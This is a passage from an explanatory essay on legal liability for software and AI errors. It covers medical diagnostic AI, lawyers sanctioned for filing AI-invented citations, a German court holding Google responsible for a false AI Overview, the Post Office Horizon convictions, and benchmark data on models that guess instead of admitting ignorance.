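| Common enterprise | Doctor, clinic and maker are all liable | Clinic and maker are both liable |

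The RISE Act's immunity probably wouldn't apply to the device, because the family doctor exercises no judgement about the photograph. The maker might argue that the doctor exercised judgement in ordering the test.

Under Pasquale's rule, Ruth gets $600,000 if the device alone missed her disease and nothing if a doctor missed it too. He justifies the difference by saying that a person might have caught the mistake. That is sometimes true, but in the first version the doctor looked and didn't catch it. If the device is more accurate than the doctor using the program, the rule also makes the maker of the safer test pay more.

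The rule gives makers a reason to keep a doctor in the process for show. A company could pay a doctor to approve 400 results an hour and then claim that its software merely assists. Courts would have to ask whether the doctor had the time, skill and information to catch the mistake, just as the Massachusetts court looked at what the prescribing doctor actually did. In Utah, this test would treat Doctronic's software as assisting a doctor in the first phase and replacing one by the third. Its maker would become strictly liable just when the state had decided that the software was reliable enough to work alone. Abbott would do the reverse and relax liability for machines that have proved safer than people.

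Pasquale's argument is stronger for prescriptions. If software renews a blood thinner prescription and the drug causes a bleed, the company's product caused the injury, as it does when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, and the case for strict liability is much the same. That case is weaker for a missed diagnosis, because diabetes damaged Ruth's eye and the device only failed to detect the damage. Many of the people the device screens might otherwise have had no test.

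Strict liability could also be expensive. At the trial's rate, the device would wrongly clear about 305 of every 10,000 people it tested. If 1 in 500 of them lost $600,000 worth of sight before their next test, strict liability would add about $37 to the cost of each test. If it were 1 in 50, it would add about $370, and some clinics would stop testing. A maker that pays for every missed case is in effect insuring people against their own disease. For diagnosis, it seems better to ask whether a competent specialist would have caught the disease, as long as the maker is held to that standard in the specialist's place.

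### The clinic and the maker as one enterprise

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* proposes addressing the responsibility gap by treating doctors, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI as a single enterprise that is strictly liable for the harm it does. A patient wouldn't need to work out whether the software, the doctor's reading or the hospital's set-up was at fault.

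Ruth benefits from the rule in both versions, and her compensation no longer depends on whether a doctor signed the result. The maker also gains nothing by adding a doctor for show. But the objection about missed diagnoses is stronger here, since the rule also covers doctors assisted by software. The rule also makes a family doctor's practice liable for misreading a photograph that nobody there could read.

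The members of the enterprise would then have to divide the $600,000, and a poor division would weaken the incentive to improve the software. Suppose better training data would cost the maker $500,000 and prevent two losses like Ruth's, worth $1.2 million. The maker would buy the data if it bore the whole loss, but if the doctor, the clinic and the maker each paid a third, the maker would save only $400,000 and would not buy it. According to the article, the rule should give everyone a strong reason to take care, but that depends on whether clinics and doctors can bargain for better software.

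Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He says that in most American states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. A powerful company could keep it that way through contracts that make the clinic cover any claim against the company. The AMA criticises such clauses in its proposals on liability, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

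A law that made the enterprise liable to Ruth could forbid those clauses and divide the cost according to whether the trial had covered patients like her. If she had a condition that the device's instructions exclude, the clinic would pay, because it used the device outside the trial's conditions. If the trial had covered patients like her, the maker would pay, because it gave the clinic a reading that the clinic had good reason to trust and no way to check. Ruth would get her money either way, without having to find out which case applied.

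## Invented citations and a false search summary: courts that ignored reliability

Doctors who rely on software can cite its error rate in court, and jurors seem to take it into account. In other cases, judges have decided who is responsible for an AI system's mistake without considering how often the system makes mistakes. In some of these cases, lawyers filed briefs citing decisions that don't exist. In another, a search engine's summary falsely said that a publisher ran scams.

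### Invented precedents

The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents showing that he hadn't sued too late, but it invented them. One named a real appeals judge as a member of the court that had supposedly decided it, as that judge's colleagues recall in the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (2026). When the court asked about the cases, Mata's lawyers vouched for them. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), the judge punished the lawyers for vouching for the cases, not for using ChatGPT.

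By February 2026, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 239 cases of American lawyers filing material invented by AI. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court had earlier considered a special rule on AI but dropped it because existing rules already made lawyers responsible for what they file.

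The existing rules proved demanding in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), which the US District Court for the District of Kansas decided the same month. Lexos, which owns patents on changing the look of a website's cursor, had sued the retailer Overstock. Overstock asked the judge to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had worked from only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image".

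Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, drafted Lexos's answer. He asked ChatGPT for precedents twice, the second time telling it to play a judge and write an order in his client's favour. The brief he filed contained eleven false or misleading uses of authority. One was *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a case that doesn't exist, cited with the number of a social security appeal that the same judge had decided. Another was an invented quotation from a real patent decision, according to which courts should not exclude experts merely for using the wrong definition. In that decision, the appeals court had approved the exclusion of expert evidence for that reason.

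Seth told the judge that he had written about 95% of the brief himself. This did not persuade her, because the invented passages were the brief's only authority dealing specifically with Overstock's argument. In a New York appeal, a lawyer who had cited at least 23 invented cases suggested that most of his citations were accurate. This did not help him either, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*.

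### What a signature promises

Five lawyers had signed the Lexos brief. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. So the rule requires lawyers to check their citations, but not to get every one right.

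Only Seth knew that ChatGPT had been used. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and his colleague Kenneth Kula had not read the brief, and their firm prohibited using AI. David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received the brief on the day it was due and read it without checking the citations. Michael Doell, the most junior, had corrected exhibit numbers and typos, and nobody expected him to question a senior lawyer's research. The judge found that all five had broken the rule.

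She reasoned that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to inquire, as the Supreme Court had decided in 1989. Joe and Kula could have avoided the problem by not signing. A court relies on signatures because it can't investigate every brief, and the judge noted that a local lawyer's name makes a filing look legitimate. If each signer could rely on the others, a brief with five signatures might not have been checked by anyone, as happened here.

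The judge fined Seth $5,000, removed him from the case and ordered him to report himself to his disciplinary authorities. She fined Joe and Kula $3,000 each and also sanctioned Cooper. She imposed no further sanction on Doell, whose superiors had put him in an impossible position.

The other signers had good reason to trust Seth, who had decades of patent experience and no record of misconduct, but the judge would not accept that trust as a substitute for checking. So courts in this setting were already ignoring a good record when it belonged to a human colleague. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, said in April 2026 that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

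### When the tool is better than a junior lawyer

None of these lawyers had evidence that their tool was reliable. Seth called himself a novice, and all the citations he took from ChatGPT were defective. These cases therefore don't settle what a lawyer should do with a research tool with a low error rate confirmed by an independent tester.

Suppose a junior lawyer gets 1 citation in 100 wrong, and an AI research tool gets 1 in 500 wrong. A 30-citation brief then has a 26% chance of containing at least one error if the junior did the research, and about 6% if the tool did. Confirming in a legal database that a case exists and contains the quoted words takes perhaps a minute, or half an hour for the whole brief. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the argument might take ten minutes, or five hours in all. At $300 an hour, the quick check costs $150 and the full check $1,500.

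The tool makes 0.06 errors per brief on average. If the quick check catches four in five of them, it costs about $3,100 per error caught. The full check costs about $25,000 per error, compared with $5,000 if the junior had done the research.

An invented case can easily cost other people more than $3,100. In Kansas, Overstock's lawyers had to compile a table of the false citations, and the judge wrote a 36-page order about them. The judge also struck out most of Lexos's authorities, although its lawyers say Lexos knew nothing about the AI. Clients in that position may have a claim for professional negligence, but would have to bring another lawsuit. ComplexDiscovery quotes a judge in Washington, D.C., who called striking a brief a weak response that "unfortunately penalizes the innocent client".

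So the quick check is still worth doing with this tool, but the full check is hard to justify in a small dispute. The full check may be worthwhile in a patent case over millions of dollars, or in a murder case like the one in Australia where a senior barrister had to apologise for citing judgments that AI had invented. A careful lawyer would also read the few cases the argument depends on, since the judge may ask about them.

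The duty to check should therefore remain, but it could require less work as tools improve. Rule 11 allows for this because it requires only a reasonable inquiry. Lawyers already treat a passage copied from an established database differently from one that a stranger recites from memory. A California appeals court was stricter in July 2026, holding that lawyers must personally verify every legal authority they cite, according to the Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026). Read literally, that holding requires the same work however rarely the tool errs.

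Restrepo and colleagues give one reason to be strict, arguing that an AI system can produce a run of correct legal analysis and then switch to invention, especially on an unsettled question with few precedents. The correct passages make the lawyer relax just before the mistake. Their mathematical model deliberately simplifies one component of a language model, and it can't show how often this happens with real tools. But it does suggest why a lawyer shouldn't check the first ten citations and assume the rest are fine. If errors cluster on difficult questions, an overall error rate of 1 in 500 would understate the risk where the lawyer most needs help.

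### The publisher Google linked to scams

Unlike a lawyer, who promises a court to check, someone who searches the web has made no such promise. Verlagshaus24 is a name used by a Munich publishing group. In January 2026, a Google search for that name and the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested after the name, brought up an "AI Overview", a summary that Google's AI writes and shows with the search results. The summary began with "Yes", described the company as known for dubious business practices, and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions, among other things.

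The Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the system had connected two publishers in the group with unrelated companies. The summary's first source was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

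On 28 May the court ordered Google to stop making most of these statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine that lists links has to act only once it knows of an obvious violation, because it can't vet the whole web and people couldn't use the internet without it. The court gave several reasons for treating the summary as Google's own statement instead:

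- The summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings.
- It made accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google has said that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), but this one did not.
- Google alone controls the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.
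- People can find their way around the web with links, so they don't need the summaries.

The court also considered who would be responsible for the statement if Google weren't. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had never accused them of anything, so no one would be responsible and the publishers would have no effective remedy.

Google's lawyers also said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered with a rule from press law about people who read only the front page. A publisher can be liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if readers could learn the truth by reading further. The summary also made sense on its own, and it carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

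This defence depends on the product being unreliable. If Google's summaries were nearly always right, users would have less reason to check them, which would weaken Google's argument that they should have. On the competence view, too, a better record would move responsibility from the user to Google.

The court didn't need to ask how good Google's record was, because it was ordering Google to stop, not awarding damages. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), this kind of order doesn't depend on fault. Likewise, a newspaper with an excellent record can hardly object to being ordered not to repeat one false story. German law usually requires intent or negligence for damages, so Google's testing and error rates could become relevant if the publishers sued for lost sales.

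Other German courts are divided. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a common direction in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich, and expects Germany's highest civil court to consider the question in an appeal from Hamm. But on 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over Google's summaries. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the German law firm Grünecker, the court found that users understand the summaries to come from other people's websites. The two courts disagree partly about what ordinary users believe, which a survey could help settle.

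### The ownership view

Two years earlier, Air Canada tried a bolder defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after refusing a passenger a discount that its chatbot had promised. It told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's promises as for anything else on its website.

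In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) generalizes from the Canadian and German cases, arguing that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it that way. A company is responsible for the summaries its human writers produce and the contracts its human agents sign. If it could escape that responsibility by using software, it would have a reason to replace careful people with careless machines, because the machines would be cheaper and nobody would have to pay for their mistakes.

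On this view, a good record doesn't matter for the same reason it doesn't matter with employees. An employer pays for a driver's careless crash even if the driver has had thirty accident-free years.

But an employer usually pays only when the employee has done something wrong. Software can't be careless, so a court would have to ask, as Abbott does, whether a careful person would have done the same. The Munich summary clearly fails that test, because a writer who called a company fraudulent and cited an article that never mentioned it would be careless. If a summary repeated an error from a respected newspaper, a careful writer might have done the same. Schneier's analogy therefore doesn't make the company running the software pay for every mistake.

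*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that every output of a machine-learning system results from human choices, even when nobody intended that output. People choose the system's training goal and data, a company decides where to deploy it and with what safeguards, a user types a request, and somebody is supposed to watch for harm afterwards. Hilbert argues that courts should trace these choices and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how far they could foresee the harm.

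Hilbert compares the process to raising a child, which is awkward for his argument because Sparrow used the same comparison to excuse the programmers of an autonomous weapon. The comparison also fits Google badly, since parents don't have their children answer billions of questions and can't rewrite a child's instructions after a complaint. Hilbert accepts that people are less responsible for results that were hard to foresee, so tracing an output to somebody's choice doesn't by itself show that the person deserves blame.

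His method can also account for the user's role. Seth asked ChatGPT for an order with a particular conclusion and supporting case law, so much of the specific intention behind the false brief was his. The person who searched for Verlagshaus24 only asked a question, in words that Google had suggested. That helps to explain why the user answered for the error in Kansas and the company did in Munich. In both cases, the party that answered for the error had presented the AI's words as its own, Seth by signing them and Google by publishing them as an answer.

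### Objections

One objection is that the ownership view ignores what users knew. Suppose a traveller coaxes an airline's chatbot into offering a one-dollar flight to Tokyo, then demands the ticket, knowing that no airline would agree to this. If a human clerk had made the offer, the law of agency would generally not hold the airline to it, because the traveller had no good reason to believe the clerk had authority to make it. So the rule should be that a company answers to people who reasonably relied on its system.

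That doesn't help Google much against the publishers, who hadn't relied on anything. Readers' knowledge affects the publishers' claim only if it reduced the harm, for example because every reader ignored the summary. In Kansas, the well-publicised risk of invented citations counted against the users. The judge held that any competent lawyer should have known about it, even though Seth said he hadn't.

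Another objection is that liability could discourage tools that do more good than harm. Suppose Google's summaries correctly warn readers about 95 fraudulent companies and wrongly accuse 2 honest ones. If each correct warning saves readers €10,000 and each false accusation costs a company €50,000, the summaries do €950,000 of good and €100,000 of harm. But Google might earn only €20,000 from advertising on those searches, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would be better off not answering questions about fraud. Grünecker likewise fears that treating every summary as Google's own statement would make search companies too restrictive.

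This is a stronger argument for search summaries than for robotaxis, because passengers pay for rides but readers don't pay for warnings. But many readers would have found the warnings through ordinary links, so the loss would be less than €950,000. Also, the Munich order only requires Google to stop making particular false statements that the publishers had already complained about, not to pay for every error.

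Smaller companies may find liability harder to bear. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal registry for AI agents. They argue that strict liability for deployers would hold back the use of these agents unless deployers could manage and insure the risk. A verified record would help, because an insurer could use it to set a price.

This problem is less apparent in the lawyers' cases, at least in what the judge intended. Seth promised never again to use AI to find cases, and Joe's firm already had its ban. The Kansas judge found both policies inadequate and wanted procedures for checking citations. She stressed that Seth's offence was using a tool he didn't understand and failing to verify its output.

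Schneier accepts that the Munich ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries. He cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of them and calculates that, at more than 5 trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, and he grants that most of the errors are harmless. But an error rate a hundred times lower would still leave many false summaries, some of them about real people.

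Google could be required to check a summary only after someone complains, a compromise the Munich court considered but didn't adopt. That would keep most summaries running at a modest cost. It would do less for Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. A complaint could have corrected that summary only after people had read it.

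## The Post Office Horizon convictions: when a computer is presumed reliable

Horizon was ordinary accounting software that did not use AI. The Post Office, which the British government owns, used it to work out how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Judges in Kansas and Munich did not consider how reliable a tool was. In the Horizon cases, English courts presumed that the software was reliable, which contributed to the convictions of hundreds of innocent people.

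### Shortfalls nobody could explain

Self-employed operators called sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches. In 1999 they began using Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, the operator counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If Horizon showed more money than the safe held, the Post Office demanded the difference. Many operators paid it from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong, which is the crime of false accounting, so that they could open the next morning.

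English law lets organisations bring their own prosecutions, and the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 operators between 1999 and 2015. It therefore ran the investigations and chose the charges against people from whom it wanted money, and it maintained throughout that Horizon was robust. Other public bodies prosecuted operators too. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the total number of people wronged at over 900.

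One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the operators, described her sentencing in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2026). She was eight weeks pregnant, it was her son's tenth birthday, and she collapsed when the judge sent her to prison.

Operators had been complaining for years. According to a timeline in Computer Weekly, they formed an action group in September 2009, and 85 of them were seeking legal help by October 2011. The Post Office ordered an outside review in 2012, and the reviewers reported a year later that two bugs had affected 76 branches. Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met in 2010 to discuss the larger bug, which had affected 62 of those branches. Their notes listed the risks if the bug became widely known, including that operators might blame Horizon for other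 shortfalls and that it might affect court cases.

More than 550 operators sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found largely in their favour. Mr Justice Fraser held that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, that the later version was better but still had bugs, and that both carried a material risk of causing false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records without the operator knowing.

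In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It treated a conviction as unsafe if the prosecution had depended on Horizon's figures and had no independent evidence that money was missing. Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single law in 2024. That law left out about 100 operators whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted with the Post Office's help. Reviews of those cases were still unfinished in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

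### The presumption and the effort to change it

English judges have long presumed that a mechanical device, such as a traffic light, was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. From 1984 the law made an exception for computers. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred a computer's output as evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output.

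In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by somebody typing in wrong data. The Post Office told the government's consultation that the section was "somewhat onerous", according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 without replacing it, so from 2000 the ordinary presumption also covered computers. A false Horizon shortfall didn't fit the Law Commission's reasoning, because it wasn't obvious, since it looked the same as theft on paper, and it didn't necessarily come from a typing mistake.

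Section 69 might not have prevented the operators' convictions. In 1993 Britain's highest court accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills were working, although she was not a computer expert. A Post Office manager who had never seen a fault could probably have said the same about Horizon in good faith.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it wasn't. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the evidence needed to do this. An operator could see a screen and some printouts, while Fujitsu held the detailed records.

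Baroness Kidron told the Lords about a similar case at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Wales, where prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records because the computer held no trace of readings they said they had taken. The trial collapsed three years later, when it emerged that an engineer fixing a bug had removed the data.

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings. Those aren't mere recordings, but the government must approve each model of breathalyser before police can use its readings in court, and nobody had tested Horizon in that way.

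In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed replacing the presumption with a test under which courts would admit challenged computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, opposed this in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). She said that about 90% of criminal cases involve computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial, and that good defence lawyers would challenge all of it. In a rape case that depends on social media messages, the prosecution might then need a statement from a foreign company that British police can't compel to give one.

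Levitt preferred to ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, to require more disclosure when computer-generated evidence could decide an issue in the case. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law on 8 May 2026 without changing the presumption. A week earlier, the committee's agenda had included rules to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), a more modest aim than Chakrabarti's.

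Levitt also reported that people who answered the call for evidence disagreed about whether the presumption was a problem. Some thought the Horizon convictions had more to do with prosecutors hiding information than with faulty computers. They have a point, since a defendant who had seen the 2010 notes could have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption also made it easy to hide the notes, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a system works has no reason to ask its supplier about known faults.

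Some other countries appear to have stricter rules. Lord Arbuthnot read out a letter from Levitt saying that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts require systems to have met formal test protocols. Levitt cautioned that these comparisons need more work. In the United States, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed requiring machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee received more than 70 written comments and was still considering in May 2026 whether to revise the proposal.

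### What a 99.99% record says about one operator

As an invented example, suppose that accounting software serves 14,000 branches, each of which closes 52 accounts a year, and that 1 account in 10,000 shows a false shortfall. That 99.99% record would impress most buyers, but about 73 of the 728,000 accounts closed each year would show a shortfall that no one caused. An operator who runs a branch for ten years would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one.

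Suppose 100 operators a year really do steal, and each theft shows up as one shortfall. The Post Office then sees 173 shortfalls, of which 73, or 42%, belong to innocent people. If a prosecutor tells the jury that the computer is right 9,999 times in 10,000, the jurors may conclude that the defendant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. But that figure is the chance that an honest operator's account will show a false shortfall. The jury needs to know what share of the accounts showing a shortfall belong to honest operators. Operators who miscounted their cash would raise the share of innocent people further.

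The answer also depends on how many thieves there are. If only 27 operators a year steal, 73 of every 100 shortfalls are false, even though the software is as reliable as before. The Post Office couldn't learn the number of thieves from its conviction figures, because Horizon had helped produce those convictions.

Other evidence helps a great deal. Suppose investigators look at the bank accounts of all 173 operators and find unexplained money for 60% of the thieves and 2% of the innocent. About 61 operators would have unexplained money, and only 1 or 2 of them would be innocent. Of the 112 with nothing suspicious, about 64% would be innocent. Finding no trace of the missing money is therefore evidence in the operator's favour, and investigators shouldn't treat it as a sign of cunning.

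The calculation so far assumes that errors fall at random, in which case some branch would have two false shortfalls in the same year only about once every five years. A prosecutor could then reasonably treat a second shortfall as strong evidence of theft. But bugs tend to come back wherever the conditions that trigger them recur, such as a poor connection or an unusual transaction. If the 73 false shortfalls all fell on ten branches, each would have about seven, and the operators who looked guiltiest would be the ones with the worst software problem. This is another form of uneven competence that an overall error rate hides.

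At the 2019 trial, the Post Office's computing expert, Robert Worden, argued statistically from the millions of accounts that branches had closed that Horizon was very unlikely to have caused any particular operator's loss. The judge gave this argument no weight because he thought its assumptions could not be justified.

A 99.99% record would still be a good reason for the Post Office to trust its monthly totals without recounting every safe, and even to send an auditor to a branch with a shortfall. An audit would inconvenience an innocent operator for an afternoon, but a conviction would do far more harm, so it needs far better evidence.

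### The nearest human

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to the failure protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. A London robotaxi driver who sits with hands ready for an error that almost never happens is in this position.

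Medsker and Virmani (2026) add in *The accountability vacuum* that such people also prevent many failures by quietly correcting the machine, which then gets the credit for being reliable. Horizon's operators did something similar when they paid false shortfalls out of their own pockets, because the accounts then balanced and the errors were hidden. The Post Office could then point to the small number of disputed accounts as evidence that the system worked.

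The operators were in a worse position than Elish's metaphor suggests. A crumple zone absorbs the force of a real crash, but in many Horizon cases the losses blamed on operators existed only in the software's records. A better reputation for the software would also have made things worse for them, because people who trust a machine more are quicker to suspect the person using it.

The mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues measured how readily people shift blame in this way when the technology is generative AI instead of accounting software. The researchers first taught 199 participants to assess fault by asking whether someone had been careless, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories about accidental harm: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business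 data. For each story, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI. Participants faulted the AI in nearly 40% of judgements about the manuscript and the lost data, where the company had contributed to the harm, and in under 16% of judgements about the other stories. Believing that chatbots can plan or feel made little difference.

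In 97 judgements, participants assigned fault to the AI before the researchers told them it couldn't bear any. How often the AI's share of the fault then moved to the user or the victim depends on where that share should have gone, and the researchers measured this in two ways.

Suppose a participant first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, the AI's 15% should move to the company in the new split, raising its share to 55% and leaving the others unchanged. Any significant increase in the user's or the victim's share then counts as a shift. By this measure, blame shifted in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%).

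The other measure allows for people scaling up everyone's share in proportion when the AI is left out, which gives the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. Blame counts as shifting only if the user or the victim ends up with noticeably more than that. This happened in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), excluding two in which the AI had all the fault. One participant who started from the split above moved to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. The company's share fell when the AI was left out, and a victim with a $100,000 loss would recover at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

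The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people blame the wrong party, because the 73% includes everyone who scaled the shares up, which is reasonable. Even the 27% may be too high, because some people change their answers when asked again, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing anything new. The stories also gave no error rates, so the study can't show whether a good record makes the shift larger.

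In the final stage, the researchers explained various state rules for converting fault into damages and showed participants the sums as they adjusted their percentages. Participants rarely changed their answers enough to alter which rule applied. The researchers suggest letting victims collect full damages from a company that carelessly deployed or used generative AI, so that blaming the user would cost the victim less.

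The Horizon courts ruled out the possibility that the machine was at fault by presuming it was reliable, and the researchers did so by instruction. But ruling out one party doesn't show that another did anything wrong, which is also the problem with arguing that excusing a driver puts the blame on the maker.

### Before a record can count against someone

If a company wants to use its system's record as evidence against a person, it should have to disclose every error it knows about, including errors at other branches and errors it has since fixed. The fact that one bug had affected 62 branches would have mattered to an operator accused in 2010. Many operators have said that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having trouble. The company can find patterns across 14,000 branches that a single operator can't.

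The accused also needs the logs for the disputed accounts, and an expert who can read them. Medsker and Virmani argue that AI systems should record what they do as they do it, since an explanation put together afterwards may be false. Accounting software should do the same, particularly if the supplier's staff can alter a branch's figures. The logs should show who changed what and when. If the company has lost them or refuses to hand them over, the court should disregard the system's figure.

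The burden of proof is the harder question. Under Levitt's plan the presumption would stay, and a defendant would still have to raise a real issue before the prosecution had to prove that the software worked. That could be enough if the bar is low. An operator who says "I didn't take it, and I want to see the logs" has raised a real issue, even if they can't name a bug. If courts expect a technical explanation first, the new rules will help only defendants who already know what went wrong. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed instead that the prosecution carry the burden from the start, with closer scrutiny for some kinds of system than others.

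Levitt's worry about swamping the courts is a good reason not to demand proof of reliability for every text message, but it is a weak reason not to demand it when the software's figure is the main evidence of the crime. If an expert review of the logs cost £5,000, checking all 173 shortfalls in the example would cost £865,000 a year. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned with Arbuthnot, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending the Horizon cases.

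If the review exposes 95% of the false shortfalls, about 4 innocent operators remain alongside the 100 thieves, which is still too many to convict on the software's figure alone. If the prosecution must also show unexplained money in the operator's bank account, about 1 in 800 of the people it can convict will be innocent, as long as the two checks don't fail for the same people.

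## General-purpose agents that are good at one task and poor at the next

A court could at least have asked how often Horizon got its one job wrong, but a general-purpose AI agent has many jobs. It is a language model that can also open web pages, fill in forms, run programs and send messages. The same agent may summarise a contract, book a flight and pay an invoice. It may do two of these almost perfectly and the third badly, and its reports on all three may sound equally confident.

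### What the leading models get wrong

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of AI models into a single score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second by that score in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also came second for factual knowledge. But when it didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time, instead of a partial answer or an admission that it didn't know. On the same test, described in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the figure was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

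Suppose a model with the 59% rate answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to about 207 of the other 350, so nearly a quarter of its definite answers are false. A model with the 4% rate might answer only 500 correctly and give 20 wrong answers, about 1 in 26 of its definite answers. The second model would be much safer for someone who checks none of the answers, though someone who checks them all would do better with the first.

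The overall score reflects little of this difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding guesses a weight of 5%, so if the index is a plain weighted average, cutting a model's guessing rate from 59% to 4% would add less than 3 points. In the October ranking, Argon was 8 points behind the leader.

Astra's abilities also vary by field. It came first in a test covering 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was ahead overall and in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

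The research group Epoch AI gave agents tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models averaged 65% in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for employees.

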